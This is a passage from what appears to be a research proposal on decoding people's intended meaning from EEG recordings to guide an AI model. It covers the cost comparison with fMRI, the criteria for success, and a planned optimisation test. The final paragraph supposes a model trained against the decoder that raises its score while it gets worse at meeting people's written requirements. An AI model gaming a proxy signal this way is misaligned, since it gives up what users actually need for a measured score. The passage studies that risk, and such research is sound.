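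Paying 60 people for four hours each would cost 7,200 dollars. With fMRI, showing each person four interpretations of 100 requests, for eight seconds per interpretation, would take almost an hour of scanning. That would add at least 39,600 dollars, enough to pay for 1,320 hours of labelling, so it makes sense to try EEG first.

### Results for and against the idea

The idea would gain strong support if real EEG beat shuffled EEG by about five points or more, with a 95% confidence interval above zero, and also beat the text and gaze arms. Under the assumptions above, the interval would extend about three points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of three points would be inconclusive. An estimate of zero would rule out a five-point gain and count against the idea, at least for EEG and requests of this kind.

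If real EEG beats shuffled EEG but not the text arm, the signal is real, but this way of using it adds nothing a model couldn't get more easily from text. If EEG beats text but asking the person a single clarifying question works better, EEG would mainly help people who can't answer questions. That seems the most likely form of success, given how well clarification works.

The most striking result would come from trials in which the participant's choice and the EEG disagree. If she later preferred the answers based on EEG, and did so more often than when the EEG was shuffled, the recordings would contain information about her wishes that she hadn't reported. This would also be the hardest to establish, because most disagreements will be the decoder's mistakes.

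A success would justify testing whether the signal stays reliable when a model is optimised for it. Researchers would train the model for several rounds to raise the decoder's score, and after each round have new participants check the answers against their written requirements. Suppose the decoder's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and then 0.85, while the share of answers that meet the requirements goes from 65% to 68% and then 61%. The last round would then have raised the score while making the model worse at doing what people meant.
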